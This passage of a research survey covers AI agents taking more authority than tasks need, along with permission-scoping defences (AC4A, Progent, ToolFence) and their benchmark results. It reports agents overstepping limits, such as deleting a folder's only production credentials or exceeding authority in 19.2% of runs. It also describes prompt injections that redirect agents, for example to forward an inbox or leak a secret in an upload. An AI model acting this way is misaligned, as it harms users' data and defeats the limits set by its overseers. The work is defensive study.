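| Used a risk tool earlier | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

The over-privileged rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Scores on general tests fell only slightly. The largest drop was in Qwen3-4B's score on MetaTool, a test of tool use, which went from 79.4% to 76.1%. Qwen3-8B's MetaTool score did not fall, and its mathematics score fell by about one point. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning on one model, its scores during reinforcement learning fell to near zero, probably because it completed too few tasks to learn from.

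The training tasks followed the same pattern as the test, in which a standard tool fails once and then works. A model can do well by learning to call every tool twice, which won't help when a service is really down.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, found that such training may not carry over to a different test. They used reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with 1,500 tasks. For each task, they set how much authority it needed on six scales from 0 to 1: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, breadth of effect and persistence. The penalty grew with the excess on each scale:

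*excess* = max(*authority used* − *authority needed*, 0)

Writing a file that the task requires therefore brings no penalty, but reading a password along the way brings one. On new tasks from the same designers, the share of runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the model completed more tasks. These figures come from the best of three training runs.

On ToolPrivBench, the trained model's rate barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. It fell to 38.1% only after 400 more training tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, and to 26.7% when the prompt also contained a security instruction. The model seems to have learned how to behave in familiar settings more than a general preference for weaker tools.

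### Labels that show a tool's power

A model may also choose badly because it doesn't know which tool is more powerful. Parkinson and colleagues tested this by adding a note to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10", which gives a class (read, write or administer) and a cost score from 1 to 10. In a scenario about changing an employee's manager, tools that go through the normal HR process score 3 or 4, and those that bypass it score 8 or 9.

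They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models with no help, with labels, with the instruction from Yang and colleagues, and with both. They also tracked what happened after the original measure stops counting. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without help, it tried one standard tool, received an error and used a risk tool. With labels, it tried all three standard tools, received three errors and used the same risk tool. ToolPrivBench doesn't count that second run as over-privileged, although any of the standard tools would have worked if the model had called it again. With labels and the instruction, the model repeated its first call and succeeded.

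Each cell below gives the share of scenarios in which the model used a risk tool too early, followed by the share it completed without any risk tool.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% / 6.4% | 40.6% / 5.0% | 29.8% / 11.0% | 16.2% / 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% / 11.8% | 48.0% / 14.0% | 21.3% / 24.4% | 6.8% / 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% / 69.1% | 3.9% / 41.4% | 7.9% / 63.4% | 2.0% / 51.8% |
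| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% / 3.9% | 5.7% / 5.7% | 5.0% / 18.8% | 0.9% / 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% / 5.5% | 5.5% / 14.2% | 3.9% / 19.9% | 1.7% / 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% / 18.8% | 19.1% / 21.5% | 9.9% / 39.5% | 2.9% / 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% / 50.9% | 2.4% / 52.4% | 1.5% / 68.9% | 0.0% / 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% / 11.9% | 1.1% / 14.7% | 0.7% / 30.0% | 0.9% / 20.0% |

Labels reduced early use of risk tools on every model except Claude, which almost never used them early even without labels. But on most models, the labels mainly changed the order in which the model tried its tools. On Qwen3.5-397B, early use fell by 19.3 percentage points and later use rose by 15.1. A low rate of early use, the original measure, can therefore be falsely reassuring. Without help, Kimi used a risk tool too early in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used one at some point in 87.3%.

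The instruction led to more safe completions than labels did, probably because it includes a direction to retry and labels don't. Adding labels to the instruction helped further on five models, but GPT-5.2 and Claude did better with the instruction alone.

Llama completed 82.0% of scenarios without labels but only 45.2% with them, because with labels it more often called tools that didn't exist. Claude's completion rates were low because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Many users would prefer that to a forced change in the employee database.

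The content of the labels mattered. Notes about each tool's response time didn't reduce early use on any model, and they raised it by 12.1 points on DeepSeek. In a smaller test on the two Qwen3 models, labels of "low", "medium" or "high" worked at least as well as exact costs. Labels that gave only the class helped one model but not the other.

Replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers preserved most of the benefit, but real labels may have worse errors. A developer who wants agents to use their tool has a reason to understate its power, and an attacker who can edit descriptions can label the most dangerous tool "read". Parkinson and colleagues therefore want labels to come from a source that the agent's input can't change. An administrator's own list would qualify, whereas MCP's read-only and destructive labels come from whoever runs the server.

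A single number also can't rank every pair of permissions. Suppose one permission lets an agent read everyone's calendar and another lets it read and change only the user's own. Either may be enough to find a free hour, but each allows something the other doesn't. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds that 29.8–33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's API for its cloud services, have more than one minimal set of permissions, compared with 3.2% of Google tasks. It recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems better than reducing them to a score of 4 or 5.

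### How far other tests agree

The tests consistently show that models often take more power than they need, but the measured rates differ. Even on the same scenarios, Parkinson and colleagues measured a rate of 12.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, where Yang and colleagues had measured 55.9%. The larger models ranked in the same order in both studies, though the gap between DeepSeek and Qwen3.5-397B widened.

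Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse in *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models in email, shopping and file management. The model failed 40.3% of the time when choosing a written skill for a request and 56.8% when choosing tools for a given skill. The broader options in this test usually need fewer arguments, so they are easier to call. Models failed 3–17% of skill choices when the request's wording made the necessary authority fairly explicit, and 75–87% when it suggested a broader scope than the task needed.

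The tool-choice figures probably overstate the danger, because the test counts any tool outside the reference answer as over-privileged, even a harmless extra one. But the result on convenience is useful to interface designers. If the narrow tool needs five arguments and the broad one needs none, agents will tend to use the broad one.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested complete coding products on 500 harmless requests. In one, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that held the only copy of some production credentials, and three of the four products deleted the credentials. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it could touch, but overstepped in 17.1% without that text. The software around the model had an even larger effect, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepping in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on the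 product. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. *SNARE* (2026), which adapts its scenarios to provoke overstepping, reports an overall rate of 19.5%.

Models also have trouble working out permissions in advance. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, they had to decide which files an agent could read, write or run for each of 120 terminal tasks. They often left out permissions the task needed while granting others it didn't, so asking a model to be stricter or more generous would fix only one of these errors. With more reasoning, each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently. Models did better when they first listed everything the task would touch and then checked each entry.

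### Rare mistakes and deliberate attacks

Even an agent that rarely uses a risk tool too early is likely to do so at least once over enough tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate in ToolPrivBench was 1.5%. If an agent had an independent 1.5% chance of making this mistake in each of 200 similar situations, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 95%. That may be acceptable when the agent is tidying a calendar, but one wrong choice could be enough to lose a database.

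These tests are also weak evidence of how an agent behaves under attack, because an attacker looks for the cases where it fails. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools connected to real services and injected instructions into the material the models read. The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average. An attacker might not need to inject instructions if they can make the standard tool fail and the agent then turns to the more powerful one by itself.

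All these models have successors, which may choose better. ToolPrivBench's simulated tools also fail very predictably. A real service may stay down for hours, or it may report an error after making the change, in which case retrying could also do harm.

### Restraint alongside enforcement

Better choices by the agent are most valuable where nobody can make a permission finer, as with the SmartThings permission that covers both locking and unlocking a door. A runtime can withhold the unlock tool before a task starts, but a household that wants its agent to let in the cleaner and lock up afterward has to provide both tools. Unless the unlock tool enforces a schedule, the agent must then choose not to unlock the door again that day. Training the agent or adding a label to the unlock tool could make a mistake less likely, and a label requires no change to the SmartThings API.

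Choosing less powerful tools should also reduce refused calls. An agent that calls an administrator tool on a system that forbids it wastes a turn, and may then look for a way around the refusal. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested 12 coding agents under company security policies, found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model. Where a person approves each call, fewer needless requests would leave that person more attention for the important ones. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that many people barely read them. Parkinson and colleagues didn't combine labels with enforcement, so these benefits are plausible but untested.

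Defences that block unneeded tool calls still miss some, and tightening them can stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. *Ajar* (2026) measures how many unneeded calls a defence allows, weighted by harm, and how many needed ones it permits. Two of the five defences it covers let through almost the same share of unneeded calls, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed differed by 37 percentage points between them.

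An agent that attempts fewer unneeded calls gives such a defence fewer chances to fail. According to Tu and Tu, a classifier that Anthropic uses to approve coding agents' actions missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. If training cut such attempts from 100 to 50 and the classifier still missed the same share, eight or nine would get through instead of 17. This calculation covers only the agent's own mistakes. An attacker can keep trying until one attempt gets past both the agent's training and the classifier.

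## AC4A: permissions on parts of an API

AC4A, short for Access Control for Agents, is a research framework that lets a user give an agent access to part of an API, such as one month of a calendar. It checks every call against the permissions the user has granted. Sharma and Grossman (2026) designed it because an agent that has to create one event usually gets access to the whole calendar. AC4A can separate rights that Railway's tokens and Windows's consent screen bundle together, as long as someone correctly describes which data each call touches. However, an AC4A permission to set a thermostat doesn't normally limit the temperature. Two other research systems, Progent and ToolFence, add limits on a call's arguments.

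### Resource trees

An AC4A permission combines a resource with an action. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, where every item includes everything below it. A calendar's tree might have years that contain months, and months that contain days. A permission follows a path down the tree and gives a value at each step, or a question mark for all values:

| Resource | Action | What the agent can do |
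|---|---|---|
| `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` | read | See the events on 15 October 2026 |
| `Year(?)::Month(January)` | read | See the events in every January |
| `Year(2026)` | write | Change or delete any event in 2026 |
| `CreditCard(?)::Transaction(?)::Recent(5)` | read | See the last five transactions across all credit cards |

An application can offer several trees for the same data. A calendar could have a second tree based on time intervals, which would suit a meeting from 9:15 to 10:45 better than a tree based on whole days.

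Applications also define their own actions. A calendar might define read, write and create, so that an agent can be allowed to add an event but not delete the others. Permission for one action never includes permission for another, whereas in Matter the right to operate a lamp always includes the right to read its state. A lock's maker could define locking and unlocking as separate actions, which neither SmartThings nor Matter does.

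A permission covers everything below it in the tree, so a user can't grant a month and exclude one day. It also covers whatever the application adds there later. If a calendar starts storing working hours under each day, an agent with access to the day can see them. Sharma and Grossman count this as an advantage because old permissions keep working, but the agent also gains access to data the user never considered.

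### Subtracting what the agent holds

For each call, AC4A works out what the agent needs and subtracts what it holds. The application supplies a function for each half of this job. The permission function translates a call into the resources and actions it needs, and the difference function subtracts one resource from another. The check runs as follows:

1. AC4A intercepts the call, and the permission function uses the call's name and arguments to list what it needs.
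2. For the first action on the list, AC4A starts with everything the call needs.
3. It goes through the agent's permissions for that action and subtracts each one from whatever is still needed.
4. If something is left after the last permission, AC4A refuses the call. If nothing is left, it moves on to the next action.
5. It allows the call once no action has anything left.

Suppose an agent needs to read a day's calendar from 9:00 to 17:00. It has permission to read from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 12:00 to 15:00.

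| Permission subtracted | Hours still needed |
|---|---|
| None yet | 9–17 |
| 9–12 | 12–17 |
| 12–15 | 15–17 |

The agent lacks permission to read two of the hours it requested, 15:00 to 17:00, so AC4A refuses the whole call, including the six hours the agent is allowed to read. Permission to write to those two hours wouldn't help, because AC4A subtracts only permissions for the same action from the request. The user's dashboard shows the missing hours, so the user can grant them. The agent could also ask for 9:00 to 15:00 instead.

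### Soundness and order

A permission check is sound if it never allows access that the user hasn't granted. In AC4A, this depends on the difference function, which can safely leave too much but never too little. If an agent needs three tags and has permission for one, an exact function leaves the other two. A cautious function might leave all three, which could block a legitimate call but wouldn't expose anything. The requirement is:

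*needed* − *held* ⊆ *remainder*

If every subtraction meets this requirement, anything the user hasn't granted stays in the remainder until the end, so an empty remainder means the permissions together cover the call.

Sharma and Grossman state a weaker condition, that the function must never return resources outside the original need. That isn't enough, because a function that always returned nothing would satisfy it and allow every call. They also say that a function that rounds intervals up is sound. But if the agent has permission for 12:00 to 14:30 and the function rounds this to 15:00, the agent can read half an hour that nobody granted.

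A check is order-independent if the order in which it processes permissions never changes its decision. Exact subtraction is order-independent. In the calendar example, if AC4A subtracts 12–15 first, 9–12 and 15–17 remain. Subtracting 9–12 then leaves 15–17, the same result as subtracting 9–12 first.

A cautious function's result can depend on the order in which it processes permissions. Suppose the function can only trim hours from the start of an interval, and the agent wants to read from 9:00 to 15:00 with permissions for 9:00–12:00 and 12:00–15:00. If the function processes 9:00–12:00 first, 12:00–15:00 remains, and the second permission removes it. If it processes 12:00–15:00 first, it can't trim anything, and the other permission then leaves 12:00–15:00 uncovered. AC4A would allow the call in the first case and refuse it in the second. Both results are safe, but the user would have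 trouble understanding why the same two permissions sometimes fail.

### Modelling a thermostat

Sharma and Grossman don't discuss thermostats, but their scheme can describe the one in the bedroom example. The tree could have rooms that contain thermostats, and thermostats that contain settings. The actions would be read, write and notify. To keep the bedroom at 19 degrees, the agent needs the same three rights as before:

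- `Room(bedroom)::Thermostat(main)::Setting(target)`, write
- `Room(bedroom)::Thermostat(main)::Setting(target)`, notify
- `Room(bedroom)::Thermostat(main)::Setting(mode)`, read

| Call | What it needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Set the bedroom target to 19 | Write, bedroom target | Allow |
| Subscribe to the bedroom target | Notify, bedroom target | Allow |
| Read the bedroom's weekly schedule | Read, bedroom schedule | Refuse |
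| Set the living-room target to 19 | Write, living-room target | Refuse |
| Set the bedroom target to 35 | Write, bedroom target | Allow |

The agent can subscribe to the target without being able to read other settings. The user could also let the agent read the target without being notified about it. Withdrawing the notify permission might not stop the notices, because AC4A checks the agent's calls and a notice from the thermostat isn't a call.

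The last row shows that a permission based on a resource and an action can still be too coarse. Setting the target to 19 and setting it to 35 need the same permission, so AC4A allows both. A maker could treat every possible temperature as a resource and reuse the subtraction from the calendar. Permission for 17–21 would then cover a request for 19 but not one for 35. This seems workable, but the maker would have to build it for every argument someone might want to limit. Sharma and Grossman describe the same difficulty with purchases. Limiting an agent to checkouts under $200 would require a separate resource for those checkouts, so they plan to add conditions to permissions.

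### What the case studies tested

In the first case study, AC4A protects the history of a tic-tac-toe game. Without permissions, the agent couldn't see past games. With read permission, it could list them but not delete them. Adding write permission let it delete them too.

The second example involves booking a flight using an Outlook calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The user let the agent read the calendar for June 2026. AC4A then blocked requests to read July and to add an event on 29 June. The agent could search for flights once it had permission to read them, but it needed separate permissions to book flight DL 1847 and to read the credit card.

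Sharma and Grossman repeated both studies with an agent that operates web pages. AC4A put dark boxes over the parts of the page that the agent had no permission for, so the agent couldn't see the calendar or press the delete buttons. The same permissions worked for both kinds of agent.

These studies show that the mechanism works on a few examples. The researchers granted the permissions by hand and deliberately triggered the requests that AC4A should refuse. They didn't measure how many attacks AC4A stops, how many ordinary tasks an agent completes under it, or how often developers describe a call incorrectly. They also didn't test whether users can manage the permissions. The flight booking took at least four grants, which many people would find tedious. AC4A has a mode in which a language model adds whatever permission is missing, but Sharma and Grossman call it "not secure at all" apart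 from its log.

### Wrong mappings and revealing data

AC4A cannot check whether a permission function is correct. Suppose a call reads a calendar from 1 January to 15 February 2026, but the function requires permission only for January. An agent with that permission can then read 15 days that the user never granted. The function could also require permission for both full months. That is safe for the individual call, but the user must grant 59 days for it to succeed when the task needs only 46.

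Web pages carry a further risk because AC4A leaves any element visible if no rule matches it. A configuration file maps parts of the page to resources, and the one for Outlook finds the calendar grid by the class name `ZlutZ`. If Microsoft changed that name, the rule would match nothing and the agent would presumably see the whole calendar. Sharma and Grossman wrote the file without Microsoft's involvement, so AC4A can work with sites that don't support it, but someone has to notice when a site changes. They consider writing and maintaining these mappings AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

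As with Home Assistant's logs, permitted data can reveal forbidden data even if the mapping is correct. If an agent can read this week's calendar and finds a meeting marked "weekly", it can infer that there is another next week. The calendar could hide the repeat setting, but the agent might then move one meeting in a series as if it were a single event.

Permissions also last until the user removes them. A user might let an agent change events on a particular date so that it can move one meeting. Days later, the agent could use the same permission to delete another event on that date.

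### Progent's rules on arguments

Progent checks the arguments of each tool call, so it can express the temperature limit directly. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a policy as a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions. A rule for the bedroom could be:

*allow* `set_temperature` *when* room = "bedroom" *and* 17 ≤ target ≤ 21

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, such as one that sets the target to 35. Conditions can also require an argument to appear in a list, match a text pattern or stay below a certain length, so a rule could limit an email to three recipients. Rules that forbid a call always take priority over rules that allow it, which avoids NETCONF's problem of a broad permit overriding a later denial.

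When Progent blocks a call, it normally tells the agent why and asks it to continue the user's task in another way. In one example, a user asks an agent to follow a to-do list that Alice emailed. The list says to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy allows the agent to read the 20 most recent emails and send Slack messages to Alice, but no rule allows sending email. Progent therefore blocks the forwarding, and the agent then posts the summary.

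Progent's rules apply to tools, whereas AC4A's permissions apply to resources. If one tool sets the temperature directly and another sets it by applying a scene, a Progent policy needs a rule for each. The rule for the scene tool would be hard to write because the tool's only argument might be the scene's name, with no temperature to check. An AC4A permission on the target temperature covers both tools if the permission function is correct.

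A language model writes a Progent policy for each task and can propose changes as the agent learns more. Progent compares each proposal with the current policy. If every call that the new policy allows was already allowed, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Anything else is an expansion and needs approval:

| Current range | Proposed range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17–21 | 18–20 | Narrowing |
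| 17–21 | 17–35 | Expansion |
| 17–21 | 19–23 | Expansion, because it newly allows 23 |

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the new policy with the old one. It looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. In the tests, only 6% of changes expanded what the policy allowed. A person can decide whether to approve an expansion, or a fixed setting can accept or reject all of them.

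### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with prompt injections hidden in the data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. The 1.0% result came from a setting that approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

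*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed without an attack fell slightly, from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, the share rose from 54.0% to 61.3% because the agent was less likely to be diverted from its work.

Other researchers measured weaker results in *SecureClaw* (2026), where an adapted version of Progent let through 24 of 629 AgentDojo attacks (3.8%) and completed 59 of the 97 attack-free tasks (60.8%).

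The largest drop came on tasks that require an agent to change its plan as it works. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. They built 60 tasks that all do, with more tools and about twice as many steps per task. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but also completed tasks from 53.3% to 6.7%. An agent that completes so few tasks also gives attackers fewer opportunities.

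Li, Wen and colleagues found that Progent had trouble choosing accurate permissions for a large set of tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly every useful tool. The main problem was therefore how Progent chose policies for a task, not its ability to check arguments.

Argument rules are limited too, because they can't always distinguish an attack from a legitimate task. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the example of a recipient named Lily. Some legitimate tasks involve sending her something, and so does an attack, so a policy must either allow the attack or block those tasks. Progent can check the recipient's name but not why the agent chose it. On the benchmark these tasks come from, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but completed only 69.2% of tasks.

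### ToolFence and the source of a value

ToolFence also checks where an argument's value came from. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, call their unit of permission a capability and define it as:

*γ* = (*tool*, *op*, *ef*, *r*, *E*, *κ*, {*pᵢ* ↦ *βᵢ*})

The first three parts are the tool, its operation and its type of effect, such as reading, deleting or moving money. Next come *r*, which marks whether the capability is reusable, and *E*, the evidence that the call depends on. The call budget *κ* is the number of times the agent can use the capability. Finally, each argument *pᵢ* has a binding *βᵢ*, which can take one of three forms:

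- **Fixed:** the value must match one in the user's request or a trusted record.
- **Derived:** the value must come from a particular tool's output during the current task.
- **Free:** the agent can choose any value, because the argument isn't sensitive.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. The capability fixes the recipient and the amount, and has a budget of one call. The agent then proposes these payments in order:

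| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| `send_money(Mallory, 100)` | Refuse: wrong recipient |
| `send_money(BillPay, 900)` | Refuse: wrong amount |
| `send_money(BillPay, 100)` | Allow |
| `send_money(BillPay, 100)` | Refuse: budget spent |

If the user had asked the agent to pay the account named in a particular bill, the recipient would have a derived binding. ToolFence would accept the account number from the bill but refuse one from a stranger's email. An attacker who could alter the bill could still redirect the payment.

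A list of permitted tools can't stop the payment to Mallory, because the agent needs `send_money` to do its job. Li, Cao and Xiao found that 85 (14%) of the 609 AgentDojo attacks they could classify used only tools that the user's task also required.

They tested ToolFence on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. Their version of ASB combines injected instructions with false entries in the agent's memory. AgentLAB spreads an attack over many records, and MCPTox hides instructions in the descriptions of tools. With the model Qwen3-max, the results were:

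| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with ToolFence | Tasks completed when not attacked, without and with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% / 0% | 66.3% / 64.3% |
| ASB | 40.2% / 4.2% | 71.5% / 67.2% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% / 29.4% | 62.4% / 61.1% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% / 6.1% | 67.2% / 65.4% |

The argument bindings account for much of the protection. Removing them in a test on ASB with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 5.1% to 24.0%. The share of tasks completed under attack rose only from 44.3% to 45.0%, so the bindings blocked little legitimate work.

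In another experiment, the researchers added the checks one at a time and counted how many of 285 unauthorized proposals each one stopped. Checking the tool stopped 31, and checking the source of the arguments stopped 23 more. Requiring the right stage of the task and enforcing the call budget stopped 113 each. The researchers had deliberately included wrong-stage and repeated calls in the test, so the last two numbers are weak evidence of how often such attacks occur. ToolFence allowed all 227 legitimate proposals.

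The five remaining unauthorized proposals came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. ToolFence treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it did not refuse them.

AgentLAB was harder because its attacks can make a harmful action look like a necessary step in the user's task. When an agent needs an unforeseen capability, ToolFence has a separate language model decide whether to grant it, and that model sometimes granted too much. Li, Cao and Xiao didn't test ToolFence on AgentDyn, so it isn't clear whether ToolFence would avoid Progent's losses there.

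### Permissions that run out

A limit on the number of calls requires a rule for failed attempts. ToolFence reserves one use before it sends a call. It deducts that use if the call succeeds and restores it if the tool confirms that nothing happened. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until someone determines what happened. This prevents an agent from paying a bill twice after a lost connection. Reads don't count towards the limit, so an agent could still read a thousand records.

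*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language that can limit numeric arguments and the number of calls. Agenra counts every attempt it allows toward the limit, even one that fails. This is safer for payments, but a brief network fault can use up the agent's only permitted attempt.

The order of permissions matters once they can run out, even if the check handles each call correctly. Suppose an agent has to delete files A and B, and its first permission allows one deletion of B and its second one deletion of A. Agenra charges each call to the first permission that fits and has uses left, so the agent can delete both files. Now suppose someone widens the first permission to cover either file:

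| Call | Original permissions | After widening the first permission |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | Uses the second | Uses the first |
| Delete B | Uses the first | Refused, because the second covers only A |

Granting more authority has broken a legitimate task. It also lets the agent delete A twice, once under each permission, which the original rules prevented.

A better way of choosing which permission to use up can't always solve this. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file A or B, and another allows a single deletion of file A or C. When the agent deletes A, the system has to choose a permission before it knows which file comes next. If it uses up the first, the agent can't delete B next, and if it uses up the second, the agent can't delete C. The user could avoid the problem here by giving each file its own permission, but shared limits are sometimes useful, such as allowing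 two messages in total to people on a team.

### Approved recipients and unapproved contents

A rule that approves a recipient, like the network rules of Windows containers, doesn't necessarily limit what the agent sends. Singh and Srinivasa studied a coding agent that uploads a status report to an approved service. A hidden instruction told it to include a secret from a configuration file in the upload. The agent ran in a sandbox without network access, and a program outside the sandbox delivered requests to approved addresses. Without that program, no attack caused harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. With the program, the legitimate uploads worked again, but the secrets also went through.

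The researchers then blocked any upload that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. The legitimate uploads still went through, but so did two attacks that sent the secret value without the rest of its line. For example, if the line were `PASSWORD=abc123`, an attacker could send just `abc123`.

A stricter rule required the upload to match approved contents exactly. In a small test, it stopped both attacks but also blocked two legitimate reports that were formatted differently. A version that ignored formatting differences allowed both reports and still stopped both attacks. This approach works when someone can specify the contents in advance, as with a routine status report. It is much less useful for an email the agent has to write itself.

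## Permissions derived from the task

Fine-grained permissions help only if they fit the task. The user can approve requests as they come up, an administrator can write a policy in advance, or software can work out the permissions from the task. Software is the best option for varied work, but in a test published in September 2026 it left out a needed permission in about a fifth of tasks.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* illustrates the problem using a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers store code. An older type of token with the broad `repo` scope gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them in any repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. The paper cites a report of a malicious instruction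 in a public repository that led an agent to read and publish its user's private repositories.

A newer type of GitHub token can limit the agent to reading one repository, which would have prevented that attack. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. A user who has to create a new token for each task will probably end up creating a broad one.

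### Asking the user

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes wide differences in how often current products ask for approval. Claude can show the user the function and arguments of every call to a custom MCP server. OpenAI's Codex asks only before risky operations, such as network access. People who connect Gmail to ChatGPT or Claude approve a set of permissions once, and later calls need no further approval.

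Asking the user to approve every call gives them the most control in theory, but people stop reading the prompts. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock compares this to User Account Control in Windows, which asked for confirmation so often that people learned to click through it. Users of one coding agent approved 93% of prompts, which fits this account, although most of those prompts may have deserved approval. The problem grows with the number of agents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider it crucial to establish how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and they expect the number to depend on the task.

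*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks based on real incidents, and the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Ordinary pressures in the task caused more of these violations than malicious instructions did. Asking the user a question before finishing a task could help an agent stay within its authority.

People also make mistakes when they do read the prompts. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about which data, such as an address or passport details, the assistant could share with tools. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question came with a warning that it might include such data.

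No participant made the right choice for every piece of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of them. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and nearly 38% of the time even when they recognized it as unnecessary.

### Predicting the user's answer

Wu and colleagues then tried to predict these decisions, so that software could answer some requests for the user. They gave a language model each person's earlier decisions, along with background such as age and attitudes to privacy. They also added collaborative filtering, a technique from recommendation systems that draws on the choices of people with similar histories.

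The combined system predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions correctly. It would have granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused (about 350 unwanted disclosures) and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed (about 780 needless refusals).

The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because users had allowed 69.3% of the requests, so a program that approved every request would have been right just as often. The system was right 66.9% of the time for someone with no recorded decisions, and 77.7% of the time when it had decisions from just one to four earlier queries. For one participant whose choices varied widely between topics, accuracy was only 49.0%.

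When the system answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered about a quarter of the requests and left the rest to the user. The researchers tested it only on firm decisions ("always share" or "never share") and left out cases where people wanted to be asked again, which are probably harder to predict.

A more basic problem is that the system learns what people would allow, which is often more than the task needs. If a malicious tool makes a plausible request for unnecessary data, the user may well approve it, and an accurate system would predict that approval. Prediction could therefore reduce the number of prompts but can't be relied on to remove excess authority.

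### Policies written in advance

Silverlock, who writes for the internet company Cloudflare, proposes that an administrator define a permission template for each kind of task. In one example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's two ledgers every night. The template lets it collect the report, read the ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a short summary to the finance team. When a run starts, software gives the agent only the permissions in the template that whoever started the task also has. The agent's credential expires when the task ends.

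The administrator has to settle any ambiguity beforehand, because the system refuses every action that the template doesn't name. In the example, one ledger contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The template allows support cases, but the policy withdraws that permission before the agent sees protected data, much like the history rules in ClawLess. Silverlock describes this architecture but gives no test results.

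Templates suit the nightly comparison because one template covers every run. They suit the GitHub assistant less well because its user may ask for something new every hour. Templates also need updating, and Silverlock suggests using logs to find permissions that many successful runs never used and refusals that repeatedly caused legitimate work to fail. A person would then decide whether to change the template for future tasks, since an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

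### Computing permissions from the request

Software can read a new request and choose permissions before the agent starts. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a design from Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- **Role:** each department has a fixed maximum set of permissions.
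- **Task text:** a classifier reads the request and estimates how likely it is that the task needs each permission. Riskier permissions require a higher estimate. In one setting, the minimum is 0.7 for the riskiest group, 0.5 for the middle group and 0.3 for the safest.
- **Policy:** rules remove one of two permissions that are dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read a database can't also send web requests, unless it works for the data department, whose job requires both.

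Suppose an engineer asks an agent to look up an order in a database. The engineering department's maximum set of permissions includes database reading and web requests. If the classifier's estimates are 0.93 for database reading and 0.10 for web requests, the agent receives only database reading. If the classifier wrongly approved both, the policy rule would remove web requests.

The test used 600 invented requests at a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. Each request had a label listing the permissions it needed. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. The comparison included Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples in its prompt, and a simpler method based on word frequencies.

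| Classifier | Tasks with an excess permission | Tasks with a missing permission |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
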